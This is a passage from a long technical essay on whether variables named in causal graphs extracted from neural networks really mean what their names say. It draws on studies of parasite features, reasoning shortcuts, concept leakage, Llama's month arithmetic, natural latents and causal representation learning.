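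They first trained maps to make the subject's gender control the verb's number in Pythia-1B, using 400 sentence pairs and testing on 50 more. The maps gave gender strong control over the verb, more consistently than rotations did. In Qwen2-1.5B, the maps' best score in any layer was 2.83, against 2.03 for rotations. The scores are logarithmic, so these correspond to shifts of about 17-fold and 8-fold in the odds of the intended verb form. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did just as well, with a best score of 2.53 against 2.46 for the maps, possibly because the rotations had found parasites too.

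An ordinary run of the model would show that this variable is false, because the model gives "is" the higher probability after both "the man" and "the woman". Two-digit addition is a harder case. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, and "carry the one" is a plausible name for a step in its calculation. The carry is 1 in 27 + 64 = 91 and 0 in 18 + 11 = 29, so copying the second sum's carry into the first should turn 91 into 81. This carry variable comes from a benchmark for interpretability methods. Rotations had failed to find it, but the more flexible maps found something that passed the swap test.

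Three checks suggest that the researchers had found a parasite. They first trained maps to use the same carry information to change the answer by amounts other than 10, such as 3 or 7, which no sensible method of addition would do. Every amount worked at least 96.6% of the time. This seems to me the most persuasive check, because if the test can also be passed with 3 or 7, passing it with 10 can't provide much support for "carry the one".

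They also removed the two dimensions that the map had found and let the model finish its calculation. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points. The drop is a little larger than chance would produce, but far smaller than we'd expect if many of the sums needed that step. The evidence isn't conclusive, since language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

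Finally, they moved activations to points across this two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. The inputs divided into groups along one diagonal, while the outputs changed along the other. When they repeated this for genuine subject-verb agreement in number, each input already lay in the region that produced its own output.

The claim that this particular internal quantity deserves the name "carry" fails, but Llama may still compute a carry. Sutter and colleagues point out that the model might represent it elsewhere, perhaps non-linearly.

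A parasite would mislead the app's manager differently from the mislabelled check-in. Suppose the predictor also reads users' messages, and its activations contain a good estimate of wellbeing that has no effect on the forecast, which depends only on the check-in. A map that combines this estimate with the check-in could produce a variable that varies with wellbeing and, under swaps, moves the forecast from 0.4 to 0.9. If a user became happier and her messages reflected it, her forecast would still stay the same until she changed her check-in answer, so the name "user wellbeing" would be misleading even though both facts about the variable seem to justify it.

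### Whether these matches are really illusions

Wu and colleagues defended causal abstraction against Makelov and colleagues in 2024. According to *Parasite Features*, they replied that a genuine representation in one layer may lie partly in directions that have no effect on later layers, so a swap isn't suspect just because it uses such a direction. This is a reasonable point about the layer that Makelov and colleagues studied. It has 3,072 dimensions, and at least three quarters of them have no effect on the next step, so almost any representation there would have some part that doesn't affect that step.

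Makelov and colleagues similarly concede that the difference between the genuine and illusory directions in their three-unit network depends on how we describe the network, because rotating its hidden units exchanges the two directions' roles. They think the distinction is more meaningful in real models, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

Sutter and colleagues avoid Wu's objection by changing what they object to. They argue that a parasite is misleading because it joins two unrelated directions, whether or not the network ignores either of them. The discriminative direction may have a causal effect on another task, and the steering direction may be active in normal use. They treat the earlier illusions as a special case. But their account depends on what counts as "unrelated", which they couldn't define exactly. We know from English grammar that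 gender doesn't determine whether a verb is plural. Wellbeing and reported wellbeing, though, are closely related in the world, so a researcher who found a map that joined them would have much more trouble deciding whether it was a parasite.

### Several interpretations of one network

Even without parasites, a network may have more than one interpretation. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit (the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour) can match several algorithms, and one algorithm can match several circuits.

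Sun and Toneva respond by asking the easier question of whether two networks share an interpretation, whatever it may be. Their method alters parts of a network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, to produce variants that should share its interpretation. It then checks whether the network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The resulting score is near 0 if they consistently do, and near 1 if the comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks.

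They tested this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, comparisons between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13, while comparisons within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92. Earlier studies had found that the families use different circuits for this task.

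This is evidence that networks can differ in how they do a task even when they all do it well. The method would also let the app company reuse a name from one predictor in another, if someone had already verified the name in the first. But it compares interpretations without stating them, so a high score is compatible with calling the shared variable either "wellbeing" or "reported wellbeing" in both predictors.

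### Restricting the maps

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that, with unrestricted maps, every network implements every algorithm that fits the theorem's assumptions. If a map lets a researcher control the network in all the ways an algorithm describes, they see no reason to deny that the network implements it. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. On this view, the defences of causal role are ways to pick out the implementations that do explain it.

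The most common restriction allows only linear maps. Besides being convenient, it has some justification, because later layers can easily use information in linear form. It also removes many false matches, as the Pythia results show. But it could exclude real variables. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, so several symbols overlap at different magnitudes. They know of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly, but *Parasite Features* cites growing evidence of non-linear representations. The restriction also admits parasites, so it shortens the list of candidate names but doesn't reduce it to one.

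### Preferring natural mappings

David Lewis answered Putnam by arguing that some properties are more natural than others, and that words refer to the most natural properties that fit our use of them. Having a fever is a more natural property than being on an arbitrary list of patients. Lewis's view handles Newman's lists and Putnam's paired users well, and a similar preference for naturalness would rule out an alignment map that works like a lookup table.

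Geiger and colleagues point out that a preference for natural maps needs support from outside the theory of interventions, because an unnatural map allows just as much control. Researchers could measure naturalness by counting a map's parameters, but they would again have to decide how much complexity to allow for a given gain in accuracy. They could also track a network through training to see when an internal quantity first appeared and which data produced it, much as the history of a word helps to fix its meaning. This might reveal that a variable is only a product of the map.

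The preference for natural properties helps least with ordinary proxies, such as reports of wellbeing. Naturalness can explain why the node doesn't refer to an arbitrary set of 650 users, but, like simplicity, it gives no reason to think the node refers to wellbeing rather than to the report of it.

### Requiring the match to generalise

Geiger and colleagues emphasise generalisation most. Researchers observe only a small sample of a network's behaviour and usually want to predict the rest, including its behaviour after further training. An algorithm that the network really uses should keep working on inputs that nobody considered when choosing the map, whereas a lookup table has no entries for them. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how models would handle altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can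 judge whether a price lies between two bounds might be given a price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

How much this requirement excludes depends on how different the new inputs are. The maps for Pythia models with random weights had already passed on held-out sentences. In another experiment from *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues made a sentence's topic control whether Llama judged its sentiment to be positive or negative, with entertainment standing for positive and food for negative. The training and test sentences used different nouns and adjectives, such as "movie" and "dinner" in one set and "concert" and "breakfast" in the other. The parasite still made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other label. Changing the words didn't expose the parasite because the test sentences had the same form and posed the same choice as the training sentences.

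The app's discount is a harder test of the names. The internal quantity still matches the report but matches wellbeing far less often, so only the name "reported wellbeing" generalises. The company can discover this only if it learns how its users are doing from something other than the check-in.

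## Whether accurate prediction forces named variables to keep their meaning

The views first differ on how far accurate prediction determines what a variable's name refers to. If semantic anchoring works, a predictor that gets enough different things right must use the variable "user wellbeing" to represent wellbeing. But if many alignment maps fit a network equally well, as the sceptics argue, a predictor could get everything right while the name referred to something else. We can't use the app to settle this, because nobody has recorded its users' actual wellbeing.

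Researchers can test this in networks that compute their outputs from a middle layer of concepts that people named in advance, such as "red light". If a dataset records the true value of each concept, researchers can train a network on the outputs alone and then measure how far its value for each concept is from the true one.

### Right outputs from wrong concepts

The clearest cases come from neuro-symbolic predictors, which combine a neural network with a logical rule. The network takes an image and assigns a value to each named concept. The rule, which people write, then determines the output from these values. Training adjusts only the network.

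*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato et al., 2023) analyses reasoning shortcuts, in which a model's rule and outputs are right but its concepts don't match their names. In the main example, a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights still stops the car at the right times, so training doesn't correct the mistake.

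The mistake matters when someone reads or reuses the concepts. A passenger who asked why the car had stopped would be told there was a red light, even if there was none. Marconato and colleagues also imagine an engineer reusing the concepts in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance could then mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

### Counting the meanings that fit

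The driving example is small enough to count every meaning the concepts could have. Two yes-or-no concepts give four possible states of the road. A network could report any of the four in place of each true state, so there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to reassign them. Most of these would make the car stop or go at the wrong time, but some would not:

| True state | Correct output | States the network could report without changing the output |
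|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both |
| Both | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both |

That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 reassignments that preserve every output. One is the intended meaning and 26 are reasoning shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues' general formula for the number that fit is

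Σ_α 1[rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every true state g in the training data]

Here α is a reassignment, and the term in brackets is 1 if the reassignment preserves all the outputs and 0 otherwise.

We get 27 when the training images show every state and all outputs are labelled correctly, so more images can't reduce it. Gaps in the data increase it. If no image showed a red light and a pedestrian together, the network could map that state to any of the four states, and 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 reassignments would fit. Extra concepts increase the number much faster. With a third concept for green lights, which the rule ignores, two states lead to "go" and six to "stop", so the number is 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624.

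Now suppose engineers also train the network on a second output, the ambulance's decision. In an emergency the ambulance stops only for pedestrians. "Neither" and "red light only" now each have a unique pair of outputs, so the network must report them correctly. The two states with a pedestrian still share a pair of outputs, so the network can report either state for each of them. That leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 reassignments.

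The pedestrian concept is correct in all four. The red-light concept is correct on roads without pedestrians, but when a pedestrian is present, it could be correct, always on, always off or reversed. Neither vehicle's decision depends on the light in that situation, so neither decision can be used to correct the concept.

Even without the ambulance, the intended meaning is the only one possible if the network computes "red light" from just the part of the image that contains the traffic light, and "pedestrian" from just the part that contains the road. Each concept can then depend only on its own true value. On an empty road with no red light, the car must go, so both concepts have to be off. When a red light appears alone, the pedestrian concept stays off because its part of the image hasn't changed, so the red-light concept must come on to stop the car. By the same reasoning, the pedestrian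 concept must come on when a pedestrian appears alone.

This works because someone specified where the network should look for each thing, and the outputs didn't supply that information about the names. It also depends on the rule and the data. If the car had to stop when there was either a red light or a pedestrian but not both, the network could reverse both concepts and still get every output right. If every red light in the training images had a pedestrian near it, the red-light concept could stay off permanently without causing any training errors.

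### How far this supports anchoring

The fall from 27 to 4 supports the argument from shared language. One extra use of the concepts eliminated 23 of the 26 shortcuts, and an ordinary sentence such as "she is doing well" has far more than two uses. But an extra use helps only if some output depends on the difference between the rival meanings. More check-ins, for instance, wouldn't separate wellbeing from reported wellbeing.

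Choosing helpful uses can be hard. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of research on reasoning shortcuts, gives the example of a network that reads pairs of handwritten digits. Its training data are the pair 4 and 5, with the sum 9, and the pair 3 and 2, with the sum 5. The network could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Requiring it to also output whether the first digit is larger rules out this reading, but it could then read the 3 as 4 and the 2 as 1.

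A network that confuses 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 still gets the sum and the product right, because neither depends on the order of the digits. The overview recommends asking for both, but it is wrong that only the intended reading gets them right. Asking for the comparison as well would leave only the intended reading.

Computing each concept from its own part of the input is harder for the app than for driving scenes. A traffic light and a pedestrian occupy different parts of an image, but the app's data may contain no trace of a user's wellbeing except the check-in. Even for driving scenes, according to the overview, engineers need boxes drawn around the objects or a separate detector, which can introduce errors.

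### What the experiments measured

A network that could learn a shortcut might still learn the intended concepts, so the counts don't measure how often named variables lose their meaning. Marconato and colleagues measured this in 2023 with three systems that combine a network with a rule: DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and Semantic Loss. They scored outputs and concepts with F1, which combines the share of cases a system finds with the share of its findings that are right, and has a maximum of 100.

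| Training | System | Score for outputs | Score for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, using 16 of the 100 pairs of digits | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Sums, using the same 16 pairs | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Products, using three pairs of digits | DeepProbLog | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Sums and products, using the same three pairs | DeepProbLog | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
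| Driving scenes, with labels for the concepts | DeepProbLog | 68.2 | 60.5 |

In the task with 16 pairs, each pair contained two even digits or two odd digits, so a network could exchange the meanings of even and odd digits without getting any sum wrong. All the systems in the table's digit tasks read each digit separately, but this didn't preserve the names' meanings when the data were incomplete. The Semantic Loss result is weaker evidence than the other results because that system predicts its outputs with an extra layer that can make up for bad concepts.

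Processing the digits separately worked very well when the training data were complete. The researchers trained systems on the sums of every possible pair of digits until they had 30 nearly perfect runs of each system. Systems that read both digits together learned a shortcut in 83% to 100% of their runs, while those that read them separately never did.

Recognising the driving task's 21 concepts in real road scenes is difficult even without shortcuts, and a network trained only on labels for the concepts scored 60.3. DeepProbLog, trained without those labels, scored 39.4, but its output score was higher than that of the version trained with them. Output accuracy was therefore a poor guide to which system had the better concepts.

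Labeling some concepts doesn't always correct the others. In the task with 16 pairs, adding these labels raised the concept score for Semantic Loss to 21.5 but left the other two systems below 1. Logic Tensor Networks reached 98.6 only when the researchers also rewarded the network for using a wide range of digits.

Engineers can look for ambiguous names without labeling the concepts by training several predictors and comparing them. The 2025 overview describes a method that encourages the predictors to find different solutions. One might report pedestrians as red lights and another might report red lights as pedestrians, while all of them agree about green lights. Disagreement about a name shows that the outputs don't determine its meaning. The predictors may also agree only because they have learned the same shortcut.

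Proving that no shortcut exists is harder. According to *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large task. A shortcut can rotate three or more concept values at once, so checking that swapping any two values would change an output doesn't rule out every shortcut.

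### When the network also learns the rule

An extracted causal model usually has no fixed rule, because the network learned both its internal quantities and how to use them. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to such networks.

Bortolotti and colleagues give the example of a network that learns whether the sum of two digits is odd. Its training pairs are both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. The network could learn to record 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but it gives −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. Both the concepts and the rule are simpler than the intended ones, and in their experiments networks often learned rules that were too simple.

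They don't count a difference in labelling as a failure if someone can correct the names afterwards with a few labelled examples. This is possible when a network has exchanged two concepts, or uses 0 for "yes", and its rule allows for the change. In the driving example, 216 combinations of a reassignment and a rule give the right outputs. Eight of them differ from the intended solution only by exchanged names or reversed values, so relabelling can't repair the other 208.

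Most remedies for ordinary shortcuts worked poorly here. Labeling the concepts could make them accurate without making the rule correct, so a graph with the right names might still have the wrong arrows.

Large pretrained models could do better, because they have to match words to an enormous range of images and texts. The 2025 overview suggests this may separate basic concepts such as colour and shape, much as training on several tasks does. But it also cites studies in which such models misidentified basic visual concepts, and a 2025 study by Stein and colleagues in which language models wrote programs that gave accurate answers from badly grounded symbols. Pretraining may reduce the number of possible meanings, but researchers haven't shown that it leaves only the intended one.

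### When an accurate concept carries something extra

The obvious response to reasoning shortcuts is to label every concept. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, are usually trained this way. The network learns to predict the named concepts as well as the output, and a simple final layer computes the output from the concept scores. The design is supposed to ensure that any information the network uses to predict the output passes through the named concepts.

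However, a score can be accurate about its concept and also carry unrelated information, a problem known as leakage. Suppose half of an app's users have phones and half have laptops, half of each group will stay, and the network can tell from other data who will stay. It could give these scores for "uses a phone":

| User | Will stay | Will leave |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Laptop | 0.2 | 0.1 |

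When rounded, the scores give the correct value of the concept for every user. The device carries no information about who will stay, but the exact score is enough to predict this perfectly. The final layer can use the score's first decimal place to predict the output, and a reader of the graph will wrongly conclude that phones keep people on the app.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) credits the early findings on leakage to Margeloiu and colleagues and Mahinpei and colleagues, both in 2021. A simple test from the earlier research keeps only concepts that should be irrelevant to the output and checks whether the final layer can still predict that output. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) extends this test to the whole set of concepts. In one example, the score for "young" helps a model recognise men because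 it also encodes the name of a basketball team.

Researchers now usually define leakage in terms of information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives the condition for a concept to leak information about the output as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Ĉ is the network's score, C is the concept's true value and Y is the correct output. In the phone example, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0. Scores can also leak information about one another, if the scores for two concepts are more closely related than the concepts' true values are.

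*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both kinds of leakage for four types of model, where 0 means none:

| Model | Leakage about the output | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may not mean much. The energy-based model predicts the output from the image instead of from its concepts, so there is little reason for its concepts to carry extra information. That may explain its score near zero, which looks like the best result. A graph with arrows from these concepts to the output would be misleading, even though the concepts' names might be accurate.

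The estimates also depend on how researchers make them. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested a measure of leakage mainly on artificial data, where the researchers could control the amount of leakage. The measure detected the expected trends, but its stability depended on which classifier they used to estimate the information.

### Why accuracy can cause leakage

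Leakage often improves accuracy because the named concepts leave out something that the output depends on. If a doctor's diagnosis depends on ten features of a scan and the model has names for only eight, the network can predict the diagnosis more accurately by encoding the other two in the scores for those eight. Training for accuracy then makes the scores match their names less closely.

One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the final layer uses it. This would remove all the leakage in the phone example, but the network could still leak information through its mistakes, for instance by reporting a phone for a few laptop users who will stay. *There Was Never a Bottleneck* also discusses the information bottleneck, a method whose goal is a representation that contains all the information about a concept and nothing else. Concept embedding models instead represent each concept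 with a list of numbers to improve accuracy, which leaves more room for leakage.

Another approach is to give the final layer an unnamed channel for whatever the concepts omit. *In Defense of Information Leakage* points out that removing such channels can make the outputs substantially worse, though it also counts them as a route for leakage. For a reader of the graph, a node labelled "everything else" seems better than the same information hidden under "young", but it still leaves part of the forecast unexplained.

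These measurements need true values for the concept, so any mistake in those values carries over into the measurements. If the app company uses check-in answers as its labels for "user wellbeing", the node matches its labels perfectly and shows no leakage. If someone found out how the 1,000 users were really doing and used that instead, the node would leak a quarter of a bit. The node determines the forecast and carries 0.93 bits of information about it, while true wellbeing carries only 0.68. The difference is information about people's answers that doesn't reflect their wellbeing.

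### Asking what would have happened

Even when concepts are accurate and free of leakage, a manager may not be able to use them to answer a counterfactual question about how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different. Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, in *From Black-box to Causal-box* (2025), call a type of predictor causally interpretable for such a question if all predictors of that type that fit the same data give the same answer. They prove that predictors working directly from images never meet this condition, and that concept-based predictors don't always meet it.

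Their example is a model that rates faces as attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. Smiling raises the cheekbones. The model rates a smiling man with high cheekbones as attractive. If he hadn't smiled, it would have given him the same rating only if his cheekbones would still have been high.

Suppose 60% of smiling people and 30% of unsmiling people have high cheekbones, and we want to know the chance that a smiling person with high cheekbones would still have them without the smile. Two causal models can fit these data perfectly and give different answers. In one, how a person's cheekbones look with a smile is independent of how they look without one, so the chance is 30%. In the other, everyone who has high cheekbones when serious also has them when smiling. The 30% who have them when serious are then half of the 60% who have them when smiling, so the chance is 50%.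 Hwang and colleagues give the first figure as 20%, but the probabilities they state imply 30%, and the two models disagree either way.

Their criterion for avoiding this problem is

T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W)

T is the set of features the predictor uses, W is the set that the question changes, and ND(W) is the set of features that W doesn't affect, directly or indirectly. The question about smiling is answerable for a predictor that uses smiling and gender, because smiling doesn't affect gender, but not for one that also uses cheekbones, which smiling does affect. When the criterion holds, the answer comes from estimating the features from the image, changing those in W and recomputing the output with the others unchanged.

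Meeting the criterion can make a predictor less accurate. Hwang and colleagues tested this on images of coloured digits, where the digit affects whether a bar appears at the top. The predictor that used the digit, the colour and the bar was the most accurate, but it was poor at estimating the effect of changing the digit. The best predictor for that task had to ignore the bar. All the predictors could estimate the effect of changing the colour, since the colour affected nothing else.

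The criterion assumes that the features are named correctly. In the app's graph, the node named "user wellbeing" contains the user's report, which wellbeing affects. The forecast depends only on this node, so if we accept its name, T and W both equal the node and a question about changing wellbeing appears to pass. With the correct name, T is the report, W is wellbeing, and the predictor fails.

Causal models that fit the same data can imply different outcomes if an unhappy user who reports low wellbeing became happier. In one model, she would report higher wellbeing, and her forecast would rise. In another, the trait that makes her unhappy also makes her report low wellbeing however she feels, so her forecast would stay the same.

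## Whether the predictor has a quantity that matches the name

A variable's name can also be wrong because the predictor computes nothing that matches it. A predictor can reach its answers through steps people don't expect, and a reader may then name one of them after the step she expected.

### How Llama adds six months to August

The language model Llama 3.1 8B correctly answers 82% of questions such as which month is six months after August, when the offset is at most 12 months. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, investigated how it does this.

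They had good reason to expect a calculation on a circle. Language models represent the months as points around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and small networks trained on this kind of arithmetic calculate with circles. Llama might therefore start at August, move six places around and arrive at February. A causal model of this process would have a variable called "answer month":

answer month = (start month + offset) mod 12

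Here "mod 12" means the remainder after dividing by 12, so 8 + 6 = 14 becomes 2, which is February.

Distributed alignment search seemed to confirm that the predictor has a quantity matching the name. It found the start month and the offset just before a calculation in layer 18, and the answer month just after it. Interchange intervention accuracy for the answer month reached 100%.

The researchers then copied the internal quantity from months questions into ordinary additions. When they took it from "six months after August", the model completed the addition with 14, which is not the number of any month. Such swaps produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, including some where the model added 100 to it and output 114, and never produced a month. Copying in the other direction worked about as often as the model normally gets months questions right. For example, the quantity from "6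 + 8 =" made the model answer "February" to a months question.

So the quantity in layer 18 is the plain sum, which the model converts to a month later:

| Question | Answer month | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| One month after August | September | 9 |
| 13 months after August | September | 21 |
| Six months after August | February | 14 |
| 20 months after October | June | 30 |

Swaps between months questions couldn't show that the name was wrong, because the model converts each copied sum to the month that the causal model predicts. The error shows only when the sum is copied into a problem where the model doesn't convert it to a month. When copied into an addition problem, the sums from the first two questions produce different numbers, although both questions have the answer "September".

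The wrong name would also mislead someone trying to fix the model's mistakes. When the model answers a question like the last one incorrectly, it has often added correctly and then failed to convert the result. When the researchers copied the quantity from these incorrectly answered questions into additions, the model output the correct sum in 63% of cases. The name "answer month" would instead suggest that the model had added wrongly.

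Feucht and colleagues also identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that do much of the adding, about 0.2% of the neurons in that part of the layer. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and other lengths that suit decimal numbers, but none has a cycle of 12. The circle of months appears where the model produces its answer only from about layer 22. The name "answer month" therefore matches something inside Llama, but several layers after the search first found a match.

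The study covers one model and only questions that count forward, and the researchers didn't work out how the model converts the sum.

### When two models must share a quantity

There are also reasons to expect a predictor to have quantities that match the names. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every possible meaning. Separately trained networks also tend to develop similar internal representations. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites both facts and looks for conditions that guarantee a match.

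They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with their own variables, and Alice's may be quite different from Bob's. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variables determine hers, so that someone who knew his values could work out hers. Alice can stand for the people reading the graph and Bob for the predictor.

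Alice gets this guarantee if her variable Λ is a natural latent, which means that it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means that once Alice knows Λ, she learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. Redundancy means that she can work out Λ from either X₁ or X₂ alone. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium roughly meets both conditions for two separate portions of the gas. A thermometer gives the same reading in either portion, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the detailed motions of the molecules in one portion from those in the other.

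The idea of the proof is that Bob's variables must also mediate, so everything X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through them. Alice can read Λ from either X₁ or X₂, so Λ is something the two have in common, and Bob's variables must determine it.

The guarantee also requires redundancy. Suppose Alice's variable mediates but she can't read it from X₁ alone. Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, since anyone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. His variable then wouldn't determine hers.

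Real measurements are noisy, so the conditions usually hold only approximately. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a fever or not, and a cheap test strip gives the right answer 80% of the time. A nurse has two boxes of strips, and every strip makes its errors independently. The fever mediates perfectly between the boxes. How nearly it meets the redundancy condition depends on the number of strips:

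| Strips in each box | Uncertainty about the fever after using one box | Most uncertainty that Bob's variables can leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 bits | 1.44 bits |
| 5 | 0.24 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 15 | 0.02 bits | 0.04 bits |

The last column follows from Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which sets the limit at the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. With one strip per box, this limit is no smaller than the one bit of uncertainty the nurse starts with, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With 15 strips per box, any model that fully explains why the boxes agree must contain almost all the information about the fever.

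Suppose instead that the strips respond to sweat, and are again right 80% of the time. The two boxes would still agree, and would do so more reliably with more strips. But the natural latent would be sweating. A nurse who called it "fever" would be wrong about anyone sweating for a reason other than fever.

### Whether wellbeing meets the conditions

The answer depends on which two parts of the world we choose. Suppose we choose two of the app's check-ins, a week apart, and every user gives the same answer both times. As before, 380 of the 1,000 users are unwell and 40 of those tick "fine". The natural latent is then the user's usual answer, not wellbeing. Wellbeing doesn't mediate between the check-ins, because an unwell user has about an 11% chance of ticking "fine" but is certain to do so if she did last week. Wellbeing isn't redundant either, because 0.28 bits of uncertainty about it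 remain after any number of check-ins.

Adding a different kind of evidence helps only partly. Suppose the second part of the world is a sleep log that is right about wellbeing 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the check-in's. Wellbeing now mediates between the check-in and the log, but the log alone leaves 0.69 bits of uncertainty about wellbeing. Twice that is 1.39 bits, more than the 0.96 bits we started with, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

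Wentworth and Lorell suggest collecting many weak observations into two large groups. One group might contain a clinician's notes, a sister's messages and a sleep log, and the other a friend's messages, a partner's account and heart monitor readings. If either group alone were enough to judge how a user is doing, wellbeing would meet the redundancy condition.

Wellbeing probably still wouldn't mediate between the two groups of evidence, because they would have other things in common, such as signs of the user's age and income. But it doesn't need to for our purposes, because the first half of the proof requires only redundancy from Alice's variable and only mediation from Bob's. So if a predictor's variables explained everything that connects the two groups, they would also have to determine the user's wellbeing. This is a much better reason to expect a match than the predictor's accuracy,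 but it applies only to a predictor that models both groups, and the app's predictor has only the check-in. The argument also requires the two groups to reveal the same thing, and a clinician and a friend may have different ideas of wellbeing.

Even then, the guarantee is weaker than a reader of the graph needs. In Llama, the plain sum determines the answer month, but a node for the sum should still not be named "answer month". Similarly, wellbeing could be a complicated function of 50 of a predictor's variables, none of which is wellbeing. For the two Bayes nets in the SmartVault example, such a function would mean that a direct translator exists, but the theorem gives no reason to think that training would find it.

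### Recovering variables without their names

Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover hidden causal variables from raw data such as images. They prove identifiability theorems, which give conditions under which every model that fits the data must have essentially the same variables. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual form of the result:

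Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z*_π(j))

Each learned variable Zⱼ is one of the true variables in the list Z*, perhaps on a different scale. The reordering π matches each learned variable to a true one, and the invertible function ψⱼ converts between their scales.

Suppose a user's wellbeing and her wish to appear well, each on a scale from 0 to 10, are hidden variables that affect her data. A method that succeeds perfectly might return Z₁ = 10 − wish to appear well and Z₂ = 3 × wellbeing. The data don't show which variable is which, or whether a high Z₁ means a strong wish or a weak one. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) states that, in its setting, no method can do better without further information, because the hidden variables are not observed. We could renumber or rescale them and get the same data by adjusting the function that turns them into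 observations.

This would still be much better than the situation the sceptics describe. Ten names can be assigned to ten hidden variables in 3,628,800 ways, far fewer than the sets of users in Newman's objection. Once the theorem had been used to identify the variables, a few users who are unwell but want to appear well, or the reverse, would show which one is wellbeing. Someone would have to know how those users were really doing.

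However, the theorems need data that few companies could collect. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) proves that two hard interventions on each hidden variable are enough to identify the variables, even if they affect one another in complicated ways. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes. For wellbeing, that would mean making users well or unwell regardless of their sleep, health and friendships.

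Weaker interventions change how a variable responds to its causes but don't cut it off from them. With the app's discount, for example, users' answers still depend partly on how they feel. According to the review of earlier results in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026), such interventions can leave each recovered variable mixed with its parents. Wellbeing is a parent of reported wellbeing, so a method might recover the report plus some unknown amount of wellbeing. The theorems' guarantees are therefore weakest for separating a proxy from the quantity that causes it. Sometimes a method can recover only a block of variables without separating them, for instance a block that contains both wellbeing and the wish to appear well.

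The methods can fail even with the right kind of data. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) describes a test built from a tunnel with a lamp, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. Five settings controlled the images: the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the angles of the two filters. An ordinary network trained with the true settings could recover them from the images, so the images contained the information.

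None of the three methods tested recovered the settings consistently. The method that accompanies the 2023 theorem on nonlinear mixing scored 0.285 on 60,000 real images, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match, and five runs produced very different causal graphs. It scored 0.891 on simulated images of the same tunnel. The main difference was that the simulation had no noise, which matches the theorem's assumption. Another method failed to separate the angles of the two filters, even though its data included an almost perfect measurement of one of them.

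### Whether networks represent states they never see

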